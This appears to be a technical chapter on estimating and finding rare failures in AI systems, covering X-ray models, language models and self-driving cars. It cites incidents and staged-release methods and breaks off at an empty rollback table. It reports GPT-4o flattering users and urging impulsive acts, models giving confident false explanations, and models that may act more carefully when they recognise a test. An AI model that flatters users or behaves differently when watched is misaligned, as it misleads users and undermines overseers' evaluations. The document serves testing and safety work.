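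Suppose two cars each meet a surprise about once every million miles, and testers record 1,000 surprises for each car over 1 billion miles. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring about once every 100 million miles. Testers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, repair them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring about once every 100 billion miles. Nearly all of its 1,000 recorded surprises are of different kinds, so testers have seen only about 1% of the kinds. If they repair every one they have seen, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

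The same could happen in the hospital. If the model has 10 serious failures a day and one brand of chest tube causes them all, a month of testing will reveal the pattern and one repair will stop the failures. The same 10 failures a day could also come from 10,000 different conditions that each cause one failure every 1,000 days. A month of testing would then find about 300 of these conditions, and repairing all 300 would lower the rate to 9.7 failures a day.

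A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare kinds together make up a substantial share of the total. In the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur. The severity of this problem depends on how many conditions each repair fixes. In the 10,000-condition example, each repair fixes only one. Retraining a model on images with chest tubes, however, might also help with pacemaker wires, and Koopman recommends generalising from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situation. Developers can't assume that a repair generalises without testing it on conditions they did not use to make it.

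A system can also hand some rare conditions to a person. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, expects remote assistance, in which a car requests help from a person, to matter more than people think, although he wants its effectiveness taken more seriously. The hospital's equivalent is sending unfamiliar images to a radiologist. Both approaches work only if the system detects that it needs help, and the best detectors described earlier still missed most of the hardest unfamiliar images.

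A good overall record can also hide a problem under one condition. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. According to *Data*, federal records listed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so nobody could have found this problem in the city's crash rate.

### Estimating how many cases are of unseen kinds

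Testers can estimate how much of the tail they have not yet seen. Suppose a radiologist sorts the 3,000 test images into kinds, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. One might be a patient whose heart is on the right, and another a patient with a bullet fragment near the spine. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next image is of a new kind is

U = number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of tests = 12 ÷ 3,000 = 0.4%

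At 10,000 images a day, that is 40 images a day of kinds that the test did not contain.

This works because only the 12 images are of a kind missing from the other 2,999. If the images had arrived in random order, the last one would have had a 12 in 3,000 chance of being a new kind, and the next one should have nearly the same chance. The estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

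*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method into software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not recorded. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking Enigma codes. Böhme applies it to fuzzers, which are programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to software. A "species" might be a part of the software that an input causes to run, so a computer can do the counting. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that testers can extrapolate the estimate to tests they have not yet run. The hospital could use this to judge whether another 3,000 images would lower the 40 enough to be worth the cost.

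The estimate is rough when the counts are small. If four other kinds appeared exactly twice, the approximate 95% range is 11 to 69 images a day. The estimate also depends on how finely the radiologist sorts. One who groups all foreign objects together will find fewer kinds that appear only once than one who separates coins from bullet fragments. The plan should therefore set the sorting rule first. The images must also be a random sample, because the estimate would be meaningless for a collection of deliberately chosen oddities.

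A new kind of image doesn't necessarily cause a failure. If the model handles nine in ten new kinds correctly, the 40 images produce four failures a day. Böhme uses the chance of a new kind as an upper limit on the chance of a failure, which holds if no test has failed and any failure would count as a new kind. In the hospital's case that limit is 0.4%, looser than the 0.1% from the rule of three. Good-Turing is mainly useful here for checking whether the list of test conditions is nearly complete. It also doesn't require anyone to know the right diagnosis, only to recognise that an image is unlike the others.

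An estimate can be zero even when some kinds remain unseen. It would be zero if every kind in the sample appeared at least twice, yet a sample of 3,000 images would have a 22% chance of missing a kind that makes up 0.05% of traffic, or five images a day.

### Importance sampling

Random testing wastes effort when testers already know where failures are likely. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. At most distances and speeds, the cars don't collide even if the one in front brakes suddenly. If a simulator draws its cases from ordinary traffic, nearly all of its runs test these safe combinations, and it produces too few collisions to estimate how often they occur.

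Importance sampling tests the dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Each test x gets a weight:

w(x) = how often x occurs in use ÷ how often x occurs in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of tests. Without the weights, the estimate would be far too high.

The sample plan listed 2,190 patients a year whose portable-scanner images show a collapsed lung and tubes across the chest. That is six a day, or 0.06% of images, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about two. Suppose the hospital instead takes 1,500 such images from its archive and 1,500 from the rest of its traffic. Each image of the first type has a weight of 0.0006 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0012, and each of the others has a weight of about 2. If the model misses 75 of the first type and makes no serious error on the others, the estimated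 rate of serious errors is 75 × 0.0012 ÷ 3,000, or 0.003%. That is 0.3 patients a day, or about one every three days. The hospital would need about 2.5 million randomly sampled images to find 75 such misses.

The extra precision applies only to the danger the hospital already knew about. For all other images, it now has 1,500 clean tests instead of about 3,000, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 20 serious failures a day among them instead of 10. A single failure in those tests would have added almost seven a day to the estimate. Importance sampling is therefore a poor way to look for unknown hazards, though it measures known ones well. The method also requires knowing how common the dangerous case is. If such patients are twice as common as the hospital thinks, the true rate is twice the estimate.

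Producing many failures on archived X-rays harms nobody, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. For example, an AI agent with access to real accounts could do real damage while testers measured how often it did so.

### Forecasting from how close tests come to failure

All the methods so far record each test as a pass or a fail. But a pass can be narrow, and narrow passes contain information about failures that have not happened yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to predict how a language model will behave over many more requests than they test.

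Because its output is partly random, a language model might refuse a harmful request 999 times and comply once. Someone who tried the request a single time would probably record a pass. Jones and colleagues instead estimate p, the probability that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour, either by repeating the request or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. They convert p to a score:

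s = −log(−log p)

A higher score means that the request is closer to failing reliably. The conversion stretches the range of p so that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maximums, shows that the upper ends of many distributions take one of a few standard shapes. For one of these, called the Gumbel, the following holds at the upper end:

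log(share of requests that score above s) = a × s + b

This is a straight line. The forecaster fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to rarer requests.

Suppose that in a test of a few thousand requests, one in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. The score rises by 0.5 each time requests become ten times rarer. Reversing the formula for s turns the scores back into probabilities.

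| One request in | Scores above | Chance that such a request fails | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 requests should have a failure probability of about 19%, and the developer can estimate this without having seen a failure.

Small risks add up, so the worst request is not the only concern. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk and found that it could be high even when no single request was likely to cause a failure.

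Their main experiment used up to 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 subjects, all written by a language model. They made forecasts for four models from tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, then compared these with the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000.

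A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% counts as a success if the true probability is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, so the 28% that fell outside the margin must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. However, this experiment measured the chance of one exact answer, so most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error was less than two percentage points. In a smaller experiment that counted any useful answer, the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

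Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The line fitted to the highest scores underestimated the worst request 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72% of the time. This supports the idea that ordinary requests don't predict extreme ones well.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether instructions assigning a model a role, such as a business assistant, could make it choose actions that increased its power or kept it running. The average error for the worst instructions was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently when doing real work.

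The method assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the later ones. This was true in these experiments because the researchers split one large collection at random. But real attackers change their requests when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for it. The experiments also extended the line at most a thousandfold, while a popular model handles billions of requests a day.

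The X-ray model would need a different p, because it always gives the same answer for the same image. For patients with known collapsed lungs, the hospital could use the probability that the model assigns to "not urgent". The model comes closer to missing a patient at 45% than one at 2%, though it would flag both.

### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the same forecast on real user messages that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, the largest of which was over a hundred times the size of the smallest.

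Their analysis divides the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise from having only a few high scores, which usually makes the forecast too high and may be why Jones and colleagues had more overestimates than underestimates. The second arises if the scores follow a curve instead of a straight line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when the test lacks a rare kind of input that the model will receive in use, and it makes the forecast too low.

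Children's X-rays, for example, make up 0.1% of the invented hospital's traffic, so a test of 300 images has a 74% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the ten highest scores all come from adults, and the line describes how risk rises among adults' images. A week's traffic contains 70 children's images, and their scores could be far above anything on the line. A better curve would not help, because the adults' scores contain little or no information about the children's. Some of the shortfall on the toxic messages could also come from a curve that bends upwards.

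No forecaster can recover information missing from the test, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", use the test to forecast the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the error. Training could reduce this error by making the model more dangerous, since raising the scores in the small set also raises the forecast. This happened in a trial without safeguards, where the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest probability of a serious failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk.

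They tested this method in two artificial settings, built so that the small test set usually lacked the most dangerous kind of input. In the first, a language model had to keep a password secret. The strongest attacks made up 0.32% of the messages, so a test of 44 messages contained none of them 87% of the time. Training for better forecasts reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, so the typical error became about eight times smaller. Ordinary training to lower the risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the second setting, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. There, training for better forecasts reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training did just as well, with a factor of 15.

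The improvement on the toxic messages was smaller. For these, Schwarzer and Niekum used a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible, after their first attempts had ruined the models' replies. It cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell to a little over half its former size. The forecast improved on 33 of 40 sets of messages kept out of training.

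Training a model against a score can make the score less trustworthy. The password score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by generating 8,064 longer replies from each of two versions of a larger model, the original and the trained one. The original revealed the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

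The method still needs large training sets that contain the rare kinds of input, and the researchers tested it only on new examples of the kinds they had trained on. The hospital could use the children's X-rays in its archive to make forecasts about children more accurate, but it could not do the same for the new heart-monitor patch because the archive has no images of the patch.

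## Failures that test plans miss

Test plans miss common failures as well as rare ones. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so noticeably that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update had done well in most of its tests, but none of them measured flattery, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

The table groups failures by why the test plan missed them. The examples are invented, and all but the last involve the X-ray system.

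| Why the plan missed the failure | Example | Could a better plan have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good average hid a weak subgroup | The model misses collapsed lungs in patients who have no chest drain | Yes, by scoring that subgroup separately |
| Nobody tested the quality that failed | Two images of one patient, taken a minute apart, get very different scores | Yes, if someone had thought of it |
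| The fault was outside the model | One server still runs an old version of the model | Usually, by testing the live system |
| A known condition took an unfamiliar form | The tests included pacemakers with wires, but not a small wireless one inside the heart | Sometimes |
| The world changed after the test | A new lung disease appears | No |
| The system's decisions changed its own data | Radiologists read unflagged images less carefully, and their reports become labels | Partly |
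| The model behaved differently in tests | A hospital chatbot is more careful with test questions than with patients' questions | Partly |

### Weak subgroups behind a good average

A well-known case of a hidden subgroup comes from chest X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model built on a public collection of 112,120 images. Its AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 (0.5 is no better than guessing). A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung.

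When the researchers scored the two groups separately, the AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected the easier group. The model had probably learned to look for the drain. Because a drain is a treatment, this doesn't help find untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill.

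The sample plan for the invented hospital has the same gap. It includes a row for collapsed lungs with tubes across the chest, on the assumption that tubes make an image harder to read, but no row for collapsed lungs without tubes. A model that relied on drains could meet the 5% limit for patients with tubes and miss far more patients without them.

An average across several diagnoses can also hide a model's poor performance on one of them. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five openly available models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The questions were split equally among seven findings, and half had "yes" as the right answer. MedGemma was the most accurate overall at 70%, ahead of Lingshu at 62%, but it found only 38% of the 432 collapsed lungs, while Lingshu found 67%. Lingshu also raised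 more false alarms. On a second set of images, it reported a collapsed lung in 25% of patients without one, compared with 5% for MedGemma. The choice between them depends on how much worse missing a collapsed lung is than raising a false alarm, which overall accuracy does not take into account.

Two other models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, found none of the 432 collapsed lungs. Their overall accuracy was 53% and 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the average gave some sign of the failure. Their written explanations were more misleading, because both models described fully expanded lungs in confident medical language. A doctor who read one such answer could not have told it from a correct one.

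### Finding weak subgroups automatically

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find weak subgroups. In the first, a radiologist lists the subgroups in advance and labels them. This showed that a model that found 98.1% of hip fractures found only 90.0% of the subtle ones, although there were just 38 of those. In the second, a radiologist looks for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing drains. Both methods take a lot of expert time.

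The third way is to have a program group the images by the model's internal features, then compare the groups' error rates. When the researchers did this with the collapsed-lung images, 17% of the images in the group with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few. But on X-rays of bones and joints, the same method barely separated images with metal implants, which were easier to classify, from those without. Implants appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

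Later methods also use the model's predictions. Domino, for example, groups images that have similar features in a general-purpose image model and get similar predictions from the model under test. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of Domino to a model that detects enlarged hearts. This method found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. Splitting the same images by recorded attributes, such as age and sex, revealed no group that weak.

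Low accuracy in such a group does not always point to a hidden kind of patient. In the same study, a skin-cancer model was right on 5% of a group with 721 harmless spots and 17 cancers. A model that called all 738 malignant would be right on 2%. The group may consist mostly of the model's false alarms, which Domino may have grouped because the model made similar predictions for them.

Researchers can check these methods on data whose weak subgroups they already know, such as land birds photographed over water. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) matched each known subgroup to the most similar group a method had found. They then counted how many of the ten images most typical of that group belonged to the known subgroup. The table gives the averages in percent.

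| Method | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Pairs of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping by features alone (k-means) | 5 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| HiBug2 | 25 | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| Domino | 53 | 61 | 75 | 44 |
| CB-SLICE | 83 | 84 | 91 | 100 |

CB-SLICE does much better, but it works only on models that first predict named concepts, such as "blonde hair", and then use those to predict the answer. The other rows are for ordinary networks. Training a concept model requires labels for every concept, and the method may do worse if the list of concepts is incomplete. In the invented hospital, someone would have to think of adding drains to the list before CB-SLICE could identify them.

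*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gets suggestions from a language model, such as "bicycle at night". A second model scores how well each object fits the description, and the program checks whether errors increase with that score. On failures that experts had sorted into 21 kinds, the method scored 73% on the measure used in the table, compared with 63% for a rival method. But the researchers had first corrected every prediction outside those 21 kinds. Real test data also contain errors that have nothing in common, which makes the search harder.

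### Chance findings and small samples

A search through many subgroups will turn up some on which the model looks weak only by chance. If the hospital tested 200 subgroups at the usual 5% level and the model performed equally well on all of them, about ten would still appear to differ. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured this problem for language models that search for patterns in another model's behaviour. Depending on the method, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false.

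The remedy is to use half of the test budget to propose patterns and the other half to check them on new outputs, with a stricter threshold when there are more patterns to check. This lowered the share of false patterns to about 10%, the target Madras and colleagues had set, but it also cut the number of true patterns by 36%. Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost true patterns by basing the threshold on the number of patterns it actually tested, whereas the simpler version has to assume a maximum in advance.

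A careful check can also miss a subgroup on which the model does perform worse. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, simulated tests of 150 to 160 examples, using half to find patterns and half to confirm them. When one group's error rate was 10 percentage points higher, their procedure confirmed the difference less than 4% of the time. The gap had to reach about 36 points for the procedure to confirm it in 80% of simulations. With a test set that small, failing to find a weak subgroup is little evidence that none exists.

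Someone also has to work out what the images in a group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), 15 people looked at automatically found groups and guessed where the model failed. Even when a description fit most of the images in a group, the guess could be wrong, because the model did not necessarily fail on all images that fit the description. Different people also drew different conclusions from the same group. An automatic search is most useful for giving a specialist suggestions. For example, the method in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found the chest-drain problem again and suggested a similar one, in which a model relies on heart-monitor cables to detect partly collapsed lungs. The hospital could test that suggestion before release by collecting images with and without cables.

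### A quality that no test measured

The ChatGPT update changed GPT-4o, the model most users talked to at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

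The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests of skills and behaviour, safety tests focused mostly on malicious use, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The automatic test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called that decision wrong.

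The A/B test had the same weakness as the training, because both relied on users' approval, and people often approve of flattery. Testing ten times as many users would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, but none of the release tests measured it. A test plan that traced every written requirement to a test would have exposed this gap. Such a test is not hard to design. Testers could show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check that its assessment stays the same.

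That only works for qualities that someone has written down. For other qualities, a plan can give testers' unease a formal role, for instance by requiring a release to wait until someone has turned the concern into a test and run it. Some releases would be delayed unnecessarily. OpenAI has accepted a similar risk, saying that it will block launches over qualitative concerns even when the numbers look good. It also expects to keep missing subtle problems that show up only in use.

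### Faults outside the model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three faults in the servers that run its Claude models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers three changes to the products built on those models, mainly its programming tool, Claude Code.

| Fault | Dates | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From August 5, 2025; main fix on September 4 | 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
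| Servers inserted wrong characters | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Some requests to three models |
| Servers dropped the likeliest next word | Late August to September 12, 2025 | One model for certain, probably two more |
| The product set a lower default for reasoning | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Users who kept the default |
| The product deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
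| An instruction limited the length of replies | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Three models |

The first fault sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change made the problem much worse. Once a user's request reached a wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too, so the harm was concentrated on some users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

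Anthropic tested with benchmarks and spot checks and released changes to small groups first. These evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The problem would also have been hard to see in an average because it affected a small share of traffic. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests normally and 30% on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misdirected, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.16%. Detecting that reliably would take more than half a million scored requests before the change and as many after it. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 60 requests from each. A test plan could have treated requests to the wrong servers as a weak subgroup and scored them separately.

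The second fault was easier to recognise, because Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters.

The third fault was the hardest to find. The servers used a fast approximate method to pick out the most likely next words, and it sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The error appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a differential test could have caught the fault, but only if it included the settings that triggered it.

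Anthropic's users began to complain in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation at first. The three faults behind them caused different symptoms on different systems, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

The product changes of 2026 got past testing for more varied reasons. Anthropic's tests showed that the lower reasoning setting made answers slightly worse, but the company misjudged what quality was acceptable. It considered the decline worth it for faster replies, and users disagreed.

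The deletion fault was a programming error. To save time and money, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user came back after an hour. Instead, it cleared reasoning at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the company's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff. A boundary test might have found it if the tester had left one session idle for 59 minutes and another for 61, then continued both conversations for several steps.

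Anthropic's instruction telling a model to write less passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing instructions one line at a time, and found that this instruction lowered performance by 3% on one evaluation. The company then withdrew it. The original test plan could have included that evaluation, and Anthropic now requires a broad set of evaluations for every such change.

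### Known conditions in unfamiliar form

In 2026 two companies had to recall their self-driving cars because of roadworks and fires, which every developer of such cars knows about. Waymo describes its recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers submit to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

On April 11 and 19, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled the software in 3,871 cars, and began returning to freeways on June 25. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, nobody was hurt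 and no car hit anything, so crash records had not revealed the problem.

The first repair evidently did not fix the second form of the same condition. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A test of roadworks on an otherwise empty road would not reveal the second problem. Revealing it requires a test that combines roadworks with another hazard, such as a slow truck in the next lane.

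The other company, Zoox, reported a single event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). On June 20, one of its cars, which was empty, came to a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke. Firefighters had not marked off the scene with cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it back out, and the firefighters then put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox recalled all 105 cars running the software, although its review found no similar event and no injuries.

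The Zoox software could already detect heavy smoke to some extent, and the update improved this. Zoox did not publish which fire scenes it had tested, so it is unclear whether the missing cones caused the failure. A covering array with smoke and cones among its factors would include heavy smoke without cones. But a simulator would also have to reproduce how smoke affects the car's sensors, and the earlier comparisons of simulated and real driving suggest this is the difficult part.

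A system can detect a condition and still respond to it wrongly. In May, Waymo recalled software that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Better plans can therefore catch some of these failures by varying how strong each known condition is, what surrounds it and how the system has to respond. They can't cover every form a fire scene might take, so other failures will appear once the system is in use. A form that is new to one company may be familiar to another. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) notes that shortly before the recall, the head of NHTSA had described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency workers.

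### Which failures become public

These cases are a biased sample, so they cannot show how common each kind of failure is. Zoox reported the fire to the regulator because a federal exemption programme requires it to report such events. Waymo gave no details of the construction-zone events when it suspended freeway driving in May, and they became public through the recall. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its systems. Other companies may have had similar faults and published nothing, so a long public record of failures can reflect openness as much as poor testing.

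Visible failures are also more likely to become public. Anyone can see a car among fire engines or a Thai word in an English sentence. If the invented hospital's model fails to flag a collapsed lung, the patient waits longer and can't tell why. Researchers found the chest-drain problem because the images were public and a radiologist studied the errors, an outside check that most hospital models don't get.

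### Changes that begin after release

A test can be right when testers run it and out of date a year later. OpenAI said that by 2025 people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. That made flattery more dangerous, even if the model was no more likely to flatter. Testers can't test for a use or a disease that doesn't exist yet, but they can write down the plan's assumptions, such as the kinds of advice people ask for, so that someone can check later whether they still hold.

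Some changes come from the system itself. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' reactions to its replies, so replies that pleased people shaped the next version. In the X-ray system, a similar loop could make the model look better as it does more harm. Suppose 200 sick adults arrive in a day and the model fails to flag ten. If radiologists find all ten anyway, their reports show the true miss rate of 5%. If they come to trust the model and overlook five of the ten, the reports list only 195 sick patients, of whom the model missed five. The measured miss rate falls to 2.6%, and if a new model is trained on those reports, its training data will label the five overlooked patients as healthy.

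The reading test suggested earlier, run with flagging on and off, could show part of this effect before release. But building trust and completing a cycle of retraining may each take months, so the rest will appear only in use. The hospital needs some diagnoses from people who have not seen the model's output.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if something in its input suggests that it is being tested. Test questions are often tidier than real ones, with invented names and no earlier conversation. If a model is more careful when its input has these features, good test results are much weaker evidence of how it behaves with users, and adding more questions in the same style does not fix this.

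Testers can reduce such differences by starting from real conversations that users have agreed to share. They can also ask a second model to tell the test questions apart from real ones. If it does no better than chance, the obvious clues are gone, although the model under test may still detect others. For an AI agent that can send emails or move money, the accounts and their contents have to look real too. Finally, testers can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, but only after some form of release.

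## Releasing a model in stages

Laboratory tests leave out the people who use a model and much of the data they send it. Developers can introduce both gradually by releasing the model in stages. For example, the invented hospital could replace its X-ray model with a new version in five steps.

| Step | What the hospital compares | What can go wrong for patients | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
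| Replay: run the new version on stored images | Both versions' scores with the final diagnoses | Private images may leak | Anything that changed after the scans |
| Shadow run: run it on live images without acting on its scores | Both versions' scores on the same images | The extra computing may slow the live system | How radiologists respond to the new flags |
| Canary release: give it 1% of live images | Errors and waiting times in the 1% and in the rest | Up to 100 patients a day get a worse place in the queue | Rare failures and small changes |
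| A/B test: split patients at random between versions | An outcome chosen in advance, such as time to treatment | Half the patients get the worse version | Harms that the chosen outcome leaves out |
| New places: add one hospital at a time | Results there with results at earlier hospitals | The model meets unfamiliar scanners and patients | Problems at hospitals still to come |

### Replay and shadow runs

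Many patients have a final diagnosis by the time of a replay, so the hospital can score the new version immediately. It can also use last winter's surge to test the version in June. But the test covers only what the archive kept. If the archive holds images as they were after conversion, a replay skips the conversion software and can't reveal a mistake with inverted greyscale. Privacy measures can cause similar gaps. If the hospital deletes dates of birth, the plan's rule sends every image to a person, and nobody can test the age check. Replacing each date with an invented one that gives the same age would solve this.

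A shadow run covers the whole path from today's scanners to the score. Both versions process all 10,000 images a day, so a failure that affects one image in 1,000 has a 95% chance of occurring within about seven hours, though someone still has to notice it. Radiologists can review the images on which the versions disagree, perhaps 300 a day, but this review will miss mistakes that both versions make.

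A shadow run can't show whether radiologists trust the new flags too much, because nobody acts on the new scores. In a shadow run of a chatbot, users reply to the old version's answers, so after the first message the conversation may differ from the one the new version would have had.

### Canary releases

A canary release is named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. At 1% of traffic, the new X-ray model reads 100 images a day. Children's X-rays make up one in 1,000 images, so a failure that affects all of them would occur about once every ten days. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 images, or 30 days, to have a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once.

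A full release would reach 3,000 images in seven hours, and on average it would affect as many patients as the canary before the failure first appeared. The canary's advantage is that fewer failures follow the first. If staff need a week to recognise the problem, a full release causes about 70 more failures in that time, while the canary causes 0.7.

Small changes in common errors also take time to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, the hospital needs about 200 images with reliable diagnoses, or two days of the canary. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 4,000 images, or 40 days. A 1% canary of a chatbot with 100 million messages a day would collect 4,000 messages in about six minutes, but effects that build up slowly, such as misplaced trust, would still take weeks to appear.

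It is better to choose the patients for the 1% at random, because a canary limited to a single adult ward will never include a child. It is also better to keep each patient on the same version. The hospital can run the old version in shadow on the canary's images, so that staff can see at once where the two versions disagree.

### A/B tests

A canary release is mainly for finding failures, whereas an A/B test measures which version leads to better results. In an A/B test, the hospital could assign half the patients to each version and compare how long people with collapsed lungs wait for treatment.

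A shared worklist can bias this comparison. Suppose the new version flags twice as many images. Its patients then move ahead of the old version's patients on the list, and the new version looks faster even though the radiologists read no more images an hour than before. Choosing one version at random each day and using it for everyone would mostly avoid this.

Choosing which outcome to measure needs as much thought as choosing the split. If the hospital measured radiologists' approval, it could repeat the mistake of the GPT-4o test, in which users liked a model that flattered them.

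### Adding places one at a time

Thousands of good results at one hospital are weak evidence about how a model will perform at another with different scanners and patients, so the number of hospitals tested matters more than the number of images. If three hospitals chosen at random have had no serious problem, up to 63% of the remaining hospitals could still have one, at 95% confidence (from solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05). Developers also tend to start where conditions are easy, so early success is even weaker evidence.

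The network should avoid introducing a new version and a new hospital at the same time, because if a problem appeared, staff couldn't tell which had caused it. Clear boundaries also let an operator withdraw a system from part of its domain, as Waymo did when it stopped using freeways but kept driving on other roads.

### Stop and rollback rules

The hospital should agree on the rules before a release begins, because once it is under way, its developers have reasons to explain away each bad result. These are invented rules for the 30-day canary.

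| Measure | Limit | Who decides | Time to restore the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
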